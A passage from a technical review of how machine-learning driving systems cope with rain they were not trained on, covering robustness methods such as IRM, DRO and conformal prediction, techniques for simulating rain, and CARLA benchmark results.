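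Their result for non-linear models, which include neural networks, is more damaging. They constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the practical version of the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. In conditions far enough from training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the environmental cues come to indicate the opposite label, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but one could not rule it out from the IRM score. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found that the practical version can miss invariances in very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training.

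Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, later compared it with other methods. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced a test suite called DomainBed, which they used to train 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contained several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and they held out one domain at a time for testing. They gave every method the same network designs and the same search for good settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

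The table shows three of the nine methods. Group DRO gives more weight to training conditions with larger errors. In the coloured-digits dataset, colour is a misleading cue whose relation to the label changes between conditions.

| Accuracy in the hidden condition (%) | Average of seven datasets | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training conditions | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the hidden condition |
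|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

IRM did far better than ordinary training on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the hidden condition. A developer with no labelled data from rain could not do that. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings, and that each method relies on a different untestable assumption about what stays the same.

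Specialised methods do slightly better in more recent comparisons. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9%. However, the rankings changed between tasks, and the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound did worse than ordinary training on the motors. Training directly on the hidden condition gave 99.9% on the motors, so even the best method closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and that score. All the methods also did much worse when an input was corrupted or missing,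 which is a concern for a car that relies on a second sensor in heavy rain.

Much recent work no longer tries to extract invariant features from the training data. According to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), newer methods for labelling every pixel of an image instead start from a large pretrained network and try to preserve what it has learned. This may well help, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that web-scale training data probably include most of the supposedly unseen test conditions. A car with such a network may cope with rain because the training images included rain, in which case its success is no evidence about conditions that rarely appear on the web.

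Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, replace invariance with a weaker assumption, that some rule does acceptably well in every condition. They also assume that training and future conditions are random draws from the same pool. Their method minimises the error in the worst of the sampled conditions. They prove that with enough sampled conditions, the error is acceptable in all but a fraction γ of the pool, and that a finite number of conditions is enough for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. This guarantee covers unseen weather, but it allows failure in rare conditions. If γ is 5% and it rains on 3% of days, a car could fail on every rainy day without violating it. The guarantee also doesn't apply if a team records only on dry days, because its training conditions are then not random draws from the pool.

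Developers can test whether a relation is invariant across weather by leaving one kind of weather out of training and checking whether the relation still holds there. A relation that holds in fog may still fail in rain. Even if the reason to brake is the same in all weather, it doesn't determine how early a car should brake on a wet road.

### Bounded shift: conditions can change only so much

Instead of looking for relations that never change, developers can limit how much they expect conditions to change and prepare for the worst case within that limit. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It chooses the model h that solves

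min over h of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss(h)],

where 𝒬 is a set of distributions and E_Q is the average under one of them. If the true rainy distribution is in 𝒬, the worst-case loss found in training is an upper limit on the average loss in rain.

The outcome then depends on the choice of 𝒬. The brightness rule has an error of 5% in sun and 50% in rain, and the obstacle rule has an error of 10% in sun and 15% in rain. If 𝒬 contains every mixture of sun and rain with at most 10% rain, the worst-case error is 9.5% for the brightness rule and 10.5% for the obstacle rule, so DRO selects the brightness rule. On a day of constant rain, the car is then wrong half the time. 𝒬 was too small to include such a day, so the 9.5% guarantee does not apply.

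Now let 𝒬 contain any mixture of sun, rain and a snowy whiteout. Neither rule detects anything in the whiteout, so both always drive on. If braking is right in 60% of whiteout images, both rules have a worst-case error of 60%. A third rule, which brakes at every image, is wrong in 50% of sunny images, 50% of rainy ones and 40% of whiteout ones. Its worst-case error is 50%, so DRO selects this rule and the car never moves. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) notes more generally that a very large set can give decisions too conservative to be useful.

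The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents DRO partly as a response to this problem in robust optimisation, an older method that treats every outcome in a set alike and plans only for the worst. DRO keeps some information about probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the set of distributions to plan for. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh and Kim, 2025) treats this choice as a trade-off. For certain sets, DRO is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty for how sharply the expected cost rises when the distribution moves away from the assumed one. Developers can solve the problem for sets of different sizes, plot performance against robustness, and choose a point on the resulting curve.

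Muandet argues that developers can let the operator choose how to combine the errors from different conditions, for instance as an average or a worst case. In his proposal, the trained model takes this choice as an extra setting at deployment. A taxi company in Bergen could then choose a different setting from one in Phoenix, but neither could use the setting to prepare for a condition missing from the training data.

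Many versions of DRO have that limitation. If 𝒬 contains only reweighted versions of the sunny recordings, no distribution in it includes rain. If 𝒬 also allows altered images, it can contain something like rain, but its size then depends on a measure of distance between images, which may have little to do with danger. A thin film of water may barely change the image and still make the car skid. Developers can check whether measured rainfall stays within the range they planned for, but they cannot confirm from sunny data that 𝒬 contains the real rainy distribution.

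### Regularity: scores in different conditions move together

A more empirical approach is to look for a pattern in how existing models behave. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and tested each in the original condition and in a changed one. For many of the changes, a model's original accuracy predicted its new accuracy very closely. Across 790 models tested on small photographs with artificial fog, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.0% of the variation (R² = 0.990), and for changes in brightness it explained 94.0%.

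The line is straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In a simplified model with Gaussian data and linear classifiers, Miller and colleagues prove that approximately

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new condition) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the old condition),

where α measures how much of the useful signal remains and γ how much the noise grows. (This γ has nothing to do with the fraction above.) Suppose rain halves the signal and leaves the noise alone, so α/γ = 0.5. A model with 90% accuracy in sunshine would then have about 74% in rain, and one with 99% would have about 88%. The loss is large but predictable. By contrast, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues can make a precise prediction only when the two accuracies are nearly equal.

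If rain followed such a line, developers could test a few old models on labelled rainy images, fit the line, and predict a new model's rainy score from its sunny score. Collecting more sunny data would also improve performance in rain. In these experiments, training on more images from the original condition raised models' scores in both conditions, but the score in the new condition rose only as much as the line predicted. In the brightness example, by contrast, the rule with the better sunny score did worse in rain.

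The pattern breaks in some of the cases where a developer would most want it to hold. In one dataset of medical tissue images, models were tested on images from a new hospital that used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, to R² = 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This agrees with the researchers' theory, which also requires the direction of the change to be unrelated to what the models have learned. Rain may violate this requirement by removing the shadows that a policy trained in sunshine relies on.

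A strong linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy in new conditions can also hold across thousands of models even though identically trained networks differ unpredictably, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Networks with nearly equal clean accuracy have nearly the same predicted accuracy in new conditions, so the differences between them are mostly scatter around the line. Developers choosing between several good models for the same car are in a similar position.

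Other methods predict accuracy in a new condition from a model's behaviour on unlabelled images, such as its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of this kind fail on groups of data that involve strong shortcuts, but did not find this failure on groups without them. So these methods are least reliable for a car that has learned a shortcut, and the unlabelled images do not show that it has.

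All of this concerns the accuracy of single predictions. To apply such a line to driving, developers would have to show that it also holds for closed-loop scores.

### Known structure: familiar parts in new combinations

Engineers can build some of what they know about rain into the system. A car on a level road travelling at speed v needs a braking distance of roughly v² / (2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. At 20 metres per second, the distance is 29 metres if μ is 0.7 and 51 metres if μ is 0.4. A car with this formula can calculate how early to brake on a wet road without any recordings of wet braking, as long as it has a good estimate of μ. Adaptive flight controllers similarly separate known physics from a few quantities that change with conditions, and some have a proven bound on the error.

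The more general idea is compositional generalisation, which Stanley-Clamp, Posner and Christensen (2026) define in *Beyond In-Distribution Skill* as combining elementary components that the system has already observed in new ways. A car trained in rain on country roads and in dry weather in cities might combine what it learned about rain and about cities to drive in a rainy city.

Their own work is about climate models, where they use the change of seasons as a stand-in for climate change. One of their models predicts the net radiation at the Earth's surface with separate components for clear and cloudy skies, combined as

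R_net = (1 − w_cloud) × R_clear + w_cloud × R_cloud.

A season cloudier than any in the training data requires a larger w_cloud but no new rule. On the accompanying poster, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues report that a physical model with just 38 parameters beat large neural networks outside the training distribution. Models that were more accurate on familiar data also got worse faster as the seasons changed. Combining specialised components improved robustness while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary machine learning. The results are preliminary, and radiation is an unusually easy case because physicists already know how to divide it into parts.

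Training on the right examples doesn't by itself give a network such a structure. Lopez-Paz describes a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones. The rule for carrying a digit would work at any length, but training on three digits doesn't force the network to learn it.

Developers can test a compositional system by holding out combinations, for example by training on dry nights and rainy days and testing on rainy nights. The assumption can fail in this test because headlights reflected in a wet road at night appear in neither training condition. Physical formulas can also fail. A braking formula with a constant μ gives the wrong distance when a tyre aquaplanes, because the tyre rides up on a layer of water and friction then depends strongly on speed.

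### Conformal prediction: a guarantee that an interval contains the answer

Conformal prediction doesn't try to make a model more accurate in rain. It adds a margin of error to each prediction, with a guarantee about how often the resulting interval contains the true value. For a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is

P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

The simplest version uses a trained model and a separate set of n examples with known answers. Developers calculate the model's error on each example, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the margin. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a new error is equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. This is only true if the new example comes from the same distribution as the n examples.

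Suppose a car estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its developers check it on 100 frames, 90 from dry roads and 10 from wet ones. The dry errors are all below 1 metre, and the wet errors are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 metres. For 90% coverage, they set the margin to the 91st smallest error, which is 1 metre. If half of all later frames are wet, the intervals will contain nearly all of the true distances on dry roads but only about a tenth of those on wet roads, so coverage will fall to about 55%.

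Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct this under covariate shift with importance weights. Each dry frame gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each wet frame a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so each group has a total weight of 50. The new frame is weighted too, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite. If the new frame is wet, the total weight is 105, and the margin has to cover 90% of it, or 94.5. The dry frames contribute 50 and the wet frames with errors up to 9 metres contribute 45, for a total of 95. The margin is therefore 9 metres instead of 1. A new dry frame also gets a margin of 9 metres, although 1 metre would have been more than enough.

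In their own test, on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, intervals designed for 90% coverage achieved 90.2% on data like the original. After an artificial shift in the data, coverage fell to 82.2%. The correct weights brought it back to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled data gave 91.0%. The dataset had only five input variables, though, and estimating weights for camera images is much harder.

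The weighted guarantee also requires overlap, and recent methods such as *KMM-CP* (2026) typically start from the same assumption. Without any wet frames in the data, a new wet frame should have an infinite weight and get an infinitely wide interval. That interval is useless for driving, but it shows that evidence is lacking. Estimated weights can hide this. Tibshirani and colleagues limited one classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. If a developer did the same with a classifier that separated sun from rain perfectly, each sunny frame would have a weight of about 0.01 and a new rainy frame a weight of 99. With 100,000 sunny frames, the rainy frame would make up less than 10% of the total weight, so the car would get a finite margin for rain based entirely on errors made in sunshine.

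*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls a known covariate shift a "somewhat restricted case". *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage for every shift in a class that the developers choose beforehand. They don't have to know which shift will occur, but the class must include it.

A car can be unsafe even when its coverage guarantee is valid, because the guarantee is an average over frames. If 5% of the frames on a route are wet, the car's predictions could miss the true distance in every wet frame and still reach 90% coverage. Requiring 90% coverage for each individual input would prevent this, but Tibshirani and colleagues explain that this requirement is far too strong if it has to hold for every possible distribution. At 90% coverage, a car that makes ten predictions a second would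 also miss about 60 times a minute, and the misses could all occur in one downpour.

The interval also doesn't determine what the car should do. Suppose a stationary vehicle is 30 metres ahead and the interval runs from 21 to 39 metres. The prediction counts as a success because the interval contains the true distance. But if the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on the wet road described earlier, it needs 51 metres to stop, so it will hit the vehicle. A cautious policy could have slowed the car much sooner when the intervals were wide. But the car would then see different frames from those in the expert's recordings, and the developers would have to establish coverage again for the new way of driving.

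## How rain is simulated, and how closely it resembles real rain

Developers need examples of rain to test most of these assumptions, and many of those they use are artificial. The methods range from filtering photographs to spraying water from overhead sprinklers, and each reproduces only some of the effects of rain.

### Image corruptions

The simplest method damages ordinary photographs with a formula. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and pixelation, to a standard set of test photographs at five levels of severity. D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated photographs from it. A network's score on corruption c is its total error over the five severities s, divided by the total for an old reference network, AlexNet:

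CE(c) = Σ_s error(s, c) / Σ_s error_AlexNet(s, c).

If a network's error rates at the five levels add up to 200% and AlexNet's add up to 250%, the score is 0.8. The method uses few resources and is repeatable, and the right answers for the original photographs still apply.

Four of the 15 corruptions represent weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), but none represents rain. The fog is applied without regard to distance, so it can cover a nearby car as thickly as a far one. Cityscapes-C later applied the same kind of corruptions to German street scenes. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) argue in *SHIFT* that such corruptions cannot fully represent real-world visual changes. A good score on these corruptions shows that a network tolerates damaged images, which is only part of coping with rain.

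### Rain from physics

Physical models calculate how falling drops would look to a camera. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, start with the sizes of the drops, which they draw from a gamma distribution fitted to measurements of real rain. At 8.5 mm of rain per hour, their settings give an average diameter of about 0.8 mm and 1,190 drops per cubic metre. Larger drops fall faster. For a diameter D in millimetres, their fitted speed in metres per second is

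V = −0.342D² + 3.379D + 0.340,

which gives 3.4 metres per second for a 1 mm drop and 5.7 for a 2 mm drop.

A drop of diameter D falling at speed V travels a distance V × T while the shutter is open for a time T, and leaves a streak of that length in the image. The drop covers each point of the streak for a fraction D / (V × T) of the exposure, and that fraction is the streak's opacity. With an exposure of a twentieth of a second, a 1 mm drop leaves a streak 17 cm long with an opacity of 0.6%.

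The streak also fades with distance. A drop is one pixel wide at a distance of f × D, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and D is the drop's diameter. For a 1.5 mm drop and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, this is 3 metres. Beyond that distance, the model reduces the streak's opacity in proportion to distance, and further away it replaces individual drops with a thin haze. In the test scenes, the visible streaks occupy a cube 6 metres wide around the front of the car.

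GSRAIN makes the road look wet with an image-editing network, not with these formulas. The researchers adapted the network using only 161 clear and 161 rainy images. The rainfall setting, in millimetres per hour, controls the drops and the haze but not how wet the road looks. GSRAIN then combines these effects in a 3D reconstruction of a recorded street, so a simulated car can leave the recorded path and still receive matching images.

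Wang and colleagues used these scenes for a closed-loop test of UniAD, an end-to-end driving system. When another car cut in, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and at 1.2 mm of rain per hour, but collided at 8.5 and 12 mm per hour. When it approached a stationary vehicle, it never collided, and its margin was narrowest at 8.5 mm per hour rather than 12. The test shows that the method can be used for closed-loop testing, but two scenarios with one reported result per setting are too few to show how UniAD's risk depends on rainfall.

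Lidar models also start with the drops. In a simple version, the strength of the echo from an object at distance d is proportional to

(ρ / d²) × e^(−2αd),

where ρ is the object's reflectivity and α is the rate at which rain removes light from the beam. The 2 is there because the light travels to the object and back. The simulator deletes a point if its echo is too weak to detect.

*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) describes another procedure, CascadeRS, which concentrates on wet ground. It uses pretrained networks to estimate depth and find the ground in a photograph. It then mirrors the upper part of the scene onto the ground, blurs this reflection, and adds rippling puddles, fog and ten layers of streaks. When the researchers added the effects one at a time, reflections reduced the performance of pretrained image-labelling networks more than streaks and fog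 alone did, and puddles reduced it slightly further. Renderers that draw only falling rain therefore omit much of what makes rainy scenes difficult for these networks. CascadeRS does not model drops on the lens.

### Weather settings in CARLA

CARLA, the simulator in which Codevilla and colleagues trained their policies, draws weather with a game engine. It creates rain with particle systems and effects applied to the camera image. Its 14 weather parameters cover the sun's position, clouds, rain, puddles, wetness, wind, fog, dust and the scattering of light, but not tyre grip. In the source code, clouds, rain and puddles are each set on a scale from 0 to 100, so a rain setting of 50 has no stated equivalent in millimetres per hour.

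The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, repeats CARLA's explanations of its weather settings. Clouds, rain and puddles affect only the ordinary colour camera. Wind changes the direction of the raindrops and moves the vegetation, but does not affect the car's physics. By default, then, a simulated car's lidar readings and braking are the same in CARLA's heaviest rain as in dry weather.

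CARLA's weather settings don't change tyre friction, so users have to choose a suitable value for rain and apply it separately. *Release 0.9.4* (2019) made this possible by introducing a way to change a vehicle's physical properties during a simulation. Unless an experiment included this change, success in CARLA's rain is evidence only of how well a system handles the change in appearance.

### Two simulated datasets

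Sun and colleagues used CARLA to build SHIFT, a dataset for studying how changes in conditions affect perception. It contains 4,850 driving sequences from eight locations, totalling more than 70 hours and 2.5 million labelled frames. The weather stays fixed in 4,250 of the sequences. In the other 600 it changes gradually, for example from clear to rainy and back, which is useful for testing systems that adapt as they drive.

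The researchers trained networks on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. One task was semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The score for each class is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that either belong to the class or were assigned to it. The average over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

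| Score on SHIFT after training in clear daytime (%) | Clear day | Rain | Fog | Clear night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | 83.6 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 42.8 |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 46.9 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 15.4 |

Simulated rain harmed segmentation more than fog did but harmed detection much less, so its difficulty depends on the task. Sun and colleagues also trained and tested networks on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images, and found trends and rankings of methods similar to those on SHIFT. They concluded that findings from SHIFT carry over to real data.

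Rain is an exception in their own figures for calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. For a standard segmentation network, this error rose from 3.3% in clear weather to 64.3% in rain on SHIFT's simulated images, but fell from 9.6% to 7.7% on BDD100K's real ones. The real rain may have been mild. *A-BDD* (2024), a dataset of artificially altered BDD100K images, reports that BDD100K's bad-weather images are often hard to tell from its fair-weather ones, with only small puddles to indicate rain.

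Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, made a smaller dataset, MDS-A, of simulated drone images looking down on a city. They used AirSim, another simulator, to generate six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects, and the other five each had mainly dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow. They trained one object detector on each set, then tested all six on three further sets of 1,000 images in which several kinds of weather could be strong at once.

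The detector trained without weather effects had an F1 score of 0.68 on new images without weather. F1 penalises both missed objects and false alarms. On the three mixed sets, the same detector scored 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41, but these sets combine several weather effects, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of rain alone. The detector trained mainly on rain scored 0.57, 0.32 and 0.52 on the same sets, and the one trained mainly on maple leaves did at least as well on all three. Each weather training set also contained low levels of the other effects, so the benefit may have come from training on varied images rather than from rain.

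### Editing real footage

Generative models can change the weather in a recorded video, but they are hard to train because nobody has recordings of the same traffic in sunshine and in rain. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making artificial clear versions of real bad-weather videos.

RealWeather learns from real rainy videos, each paired with an artificial clear version. To make the clear version, an image editor removes the rain from the first frame. Other networks extract the edges, depths and important objects from the whole video, leaving out puddles and other traces of the weather. A video model then uses this information to extend the clear appearance to the remaining frames. RealWeather is trained to turn the clear version back into the original video, so its target is always real rain.

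The artificial clear videos lack some features of real ones, such as sun glare and motion blur. A model trained only on them can mistake glare for a weather effect and add unnatural rain or snow to a sunny street. The researchers deal with this in two further steps:

1. They take real clear videos, convert them to the artificial style and have the model add bad weather. Training on these pairs in reverse teaches the model to turn bad weather into real clear footage.
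2. They use the reverse model to make more realistic clear versions of the original bad-weather videos, then train the forward direction again on the improved pairs.

The three stages of training used 4,000, 1,000 and 3,000 pairs of two-second videos, covering rain, snow and fog.

The model could still bend a lane marking or alter a vehicle, which would make the recorded labels wrong. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded it for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles where they were, measured by the overlap between each object's outline in the original and edited videos. Average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the network that draws the outlines, but 0.69 is too low to assume that every label is still correct after the edit.

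RealWeather received an average realism score of 4.99 out of 5 for adding bad weather, compared with 4.82 for the next best method. Another AI model assigned these scores by comparing the edited videos with real examples. On a separate measure of how much editing changed the scene's structure, where lower is better, RealWeather scored 0.04 and a general video editor scored 0.01. However, the general editor scored only 2.24 for realism, and an editor could get a perfect structure score by changing nothing.

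Ning and colleagues list several practical limits. Users describe the weather in words and cannot specify where a puddle should go. With eight high-end processors, the model produces about 2.5 frames per second, so an hour of video at 25 frames per second takes about ten hours to produce.

Other image editors make more obvious mistakes. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to add rain to three camera views of one scene, it put an umbrella over a pedestrian in the left view only. A car that combines its camera views would receive contradictory images.

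Even if rain is edited perfectly into a recording of dry-weather driving, the driving itself doesn't change, so a policy trained on the edited recording would learn to keep dry-road following distances in rain.

### Artificial rain on test tracks

Sprinklers put real water on real sensors and wet the road, so a test can include longer braking distances. But the amount of water may differ from the setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at CARISSMA, an outdoor facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. At another facility, PAVIN, settings of 17, 50, 101 and 175 produced about 19, 39, 83 and 139.

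The rain also varies from place to place under the nozzles. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, with the system set to drizzle throughout. Average rainfall along five parallel lines down the lane ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. Two cars in the same test could therefore drive through quite different rain if one kept slightly further to the left.

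Heavier simulated rain does not always make sensing harder. In one reviewed experiment, the number of lidar points on a target fell at medium to high rainfall but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The researchers attributed the recovery to a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the size and distribution of the drops.

### Why millimetres per hour are not enough

Rainfall in millimetres per hour measures the volume of water that reaches the ground. If all drops have the same diameter D and fall at the same speed V, it is proportional to N × D³ × V, where N is the number of drops per cubic metre. Many combinations of number, size and speed therefore give the same rainfall.

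At the fall speeds given by GSRAIN's formula, rain of 10 mm per hour could consist of about 1,570 drops per cubic metre if each is 1 mm across, or about 116 if each is 2 mm across. The area that blocks light is proportional to the number of drops times the square of their diameter, so it is about 3.4 times as large for the smaller drops. A common approximation is that each drop removes light from an area twice its cross-section. A lidar echo from 50 metres away would then lose 22% of its strength in the rain of small drops and 7% in the rain of large ones.

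In June 2026, Xia and colleagues proposed a way to account for these differences when comparing artificial rain with natural rain. Their instrument counts drops in a grid of 32 diameter classes by 32 speed classes. They collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain in Zhengzhou, China, over a year. For each point under the sprinklers, they selected natural samples with nearly the same rainfall and averaged the grids of those samples.

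They then calculate how similar the artificial grid is to this average, and subtract a penalty for drops in classes that are empty in natural rain and for large differences in the counts. A perfect match would score 1. In natural rain, larger drops generally fall faster. Some of the artificial samples followed this pattern, but others contained many small, slow drops, perhaps because the nozzles broke the water into a fine spray.

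A car passes through many points, so the method also assigns each path a rainfall rate by averaging the rates at its points, weighted by their realism scores. Suppose a path has one point with 8 mm per hour and a score of 0.6, and another with 14 mm per hour and a score of 0.2. The weighted average is (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 14) / 0.8 = 9.5 mm per hour, compared with an ordinary average of 11. The method adds an uncertainty range, which widens if the drops are unrealistic or lidar readings of a dummy 20 metres away fall outside the range recorded in natural rain.

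The two paths that Xia and colleagues preferred had equivalent rainfalls of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm per hour, with realism scores of 0.43 and 0.46. The narrow ranges mainly reflect how much the rainfall varies along each path, rather than the accuracy of the simulation. The realism scores show that rain on even the best paths differed considerably from natural rain. Some of the data for the second path were interpolated from neighbouring measurements. The natural samples come from one city and reach only 20 mm per hour, so they cannot be used to validate the cloudbursts that some facilities produce.

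### Judging whether rendered rain is realistic

To assess how realistic simulated rain looks in images, researchers often ask people or use a statistical comparison. Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to rate and rank rainy images. They rated real rain as the most realistic and ranked CascadeRS clearly first among four artificial methods. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave first place to an older method that draws streaks and fog but no reflections or puddles. This disagreement between people and an AI judge is a reason not to rely too heavily on RealWeather's near-perfect score, although that score came from a different AI judge.

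The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common statistical measure, compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. A lower distance means the sets are more alike. Against one collection of real rain images, CascadeRS scored 98, better than the 114 of a generative method called TPSeNCE. Against another collection, ACDC, CascadeRS scored 123 and TPSeNCE scored 112. Tijink and colleagues point out that ACDC's photographs, taken from inside a car, often have drops on the lens. The ranking of simulation methods therefore depends partly on where the real camera was.

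### Training on artificial rain

A more practical test is whether artificial rain in the training data improves performance in real rain. *A-BDD* alters fair-weather photographs by adding streaks, wet streets, puddles, drops on the lens and fog, separately and together, at five intensities. It then takes a segmentation network trained on BDD100K and trains it further on each altered set. On real rainy images from ACDC, the original network had an mIoU of 50.7%. The best version, trained on images with fairly light streaks, reached 52.1%.

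That small gain is probably an overestimate. The researchers trained many versions and, for each one, chose the stage of training that scored best on the same ACDC images they used for the final result. Extra training on images with artificial sun effects from another tool also raised the score, to 51.1%, though those images had nothing to do with rain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from further training or from choosing the best-scoring stage, rather than from the realism of the rain.

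Across all the altered sets, *A-BDD* found that a lower FID to real rain tended to go with a higher score after training. However, the set with the highest score had an FID of 126.0, slightly above the baseline's 124.1. FID can therefore help developers choose between many sets, but it cannot replace a test in real rain.

Tijink and colleagues found larger but uneven benefits. They replaced 9% of the training images with images containing artificial rain and tested two segmentation networks, SegFormer and GCNet, on ACDC. CascadeRS left SegFormer's mIoU almost unchanged, at 42.7% compared with 42.6% without artificial rain, while an older type of artificial rain reduced it to 38.8%. When classes were weighted by their share of the pixels, so that common ones such as road counted for more, CascadeRS improved SegFormer's score from 78.2% to 80.6% and GCNet's from 72.4% to 79.6%.

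The gains were mostly in recognising the ground, where CascadeRS makes its most distinctive changes. With 30% artificial rain in training, SegFormer's score rose by 10 percentage points for roads and 13 for pavements. Results for rarer classes such as buses and bicycles were more variable and sometimes worse. None of the mixtures consistently improved an object detector for cars, people and other traffic in real rain without making it worse in clear weather.

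The table compares the methods against the four effects of rain.

| Method | Appearance of the scene | Sensors | Effects of the car's actions | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | Fog and brightness, but no wet road | Camera blur and noise | No change | No change |
| Physics-based rain | Streaks and haze; wet ground in some methods | Camera, sometimes with lens drops; separate models for lidar | No change | No change |
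| CARLA's weather settings | Clouds, rain, puddles and wetness | Colour camera only | Dry grip unless the user changes tyre friction | No change |
| Generative editing (RealWeather) | Wet roads, reflections and spray | Camera, including drops and wipers on the windscreen | Movement stays as recorded | Behaviour stays as recorded |
| Sprinklers on a test track | Real water, but not necessarily a rainy sky | All sensors, though drop sizes and speeds may be unnatural | Real wet road | Only what the testers stage |

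## Simulator experiments: driving policies in weather they were not trained on

In a simulator, researchers can test a driving policy on the same street in sunshine and in rain. In early tests, where the training data already contained rain, new weather did much less harm than new streets. The most detailed recent study seems to have isolated the effect of rain in only one condition.

### CARLA's first benchmark

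*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) tested three driving systems in a new town and in new weather. The systems learned in Town 1 in four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and daytime just after rain. The tests added two new kinds of weather, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, and a new town, Town 2, with different textures and 3D models. A system completed an episode if it reached its destination within the time a car would need at 10 km/h. A collision did not end the episode.

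The first system was a modular pipeline, with separate components for perception, planning and control. The second was an imitation policy trained on about 14 hours of human driving. The third was trained by reinforcement learning on the equivalent of 12 days of driving. The table gives their results on the hardest task, driving among cars and pedestrians.

| Episodes completed (%) | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and new weather |
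|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Imitation learning | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The imitation policy scored one point lower in new weather and 45 points lower in a new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town. The result supports training in varied weather, but it is little evidence of how a car trained without rain would drive in it, because these systems had rain in their training data.

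The modular pipeline did better in the new weather than in its training weather because its perception system happened to work better there, so weather that is new to a policy is not necessarily harder for it.

The completion rate also doesn't reflect some changes in safety. In new weather, the imitation policy's average distance between collisions with other cars fell from 3.26 to 1.86 km, while its completion rate hardly changed. However, the policy drifted into the opposite lane less often. *CIRL* (2018) later added a harder set of unseen weather conditions, including heavy rain at sunset.

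Reinforcement learning has improved since 2017. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that used CARLA and still lists generalisation to unseen environments among the open problems.

### NoCrash and the effect of the random seed

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in which any collision above a fixed force ends the episode as a failure. NoCrash uses the same two towns and again includes rain in training, this time heavy rain at noon. The weather not seen in training was soft rain at sunset and a wet sunset after rain. The paper's own policy, CILRS, takes one camera image and the car's speed as input.

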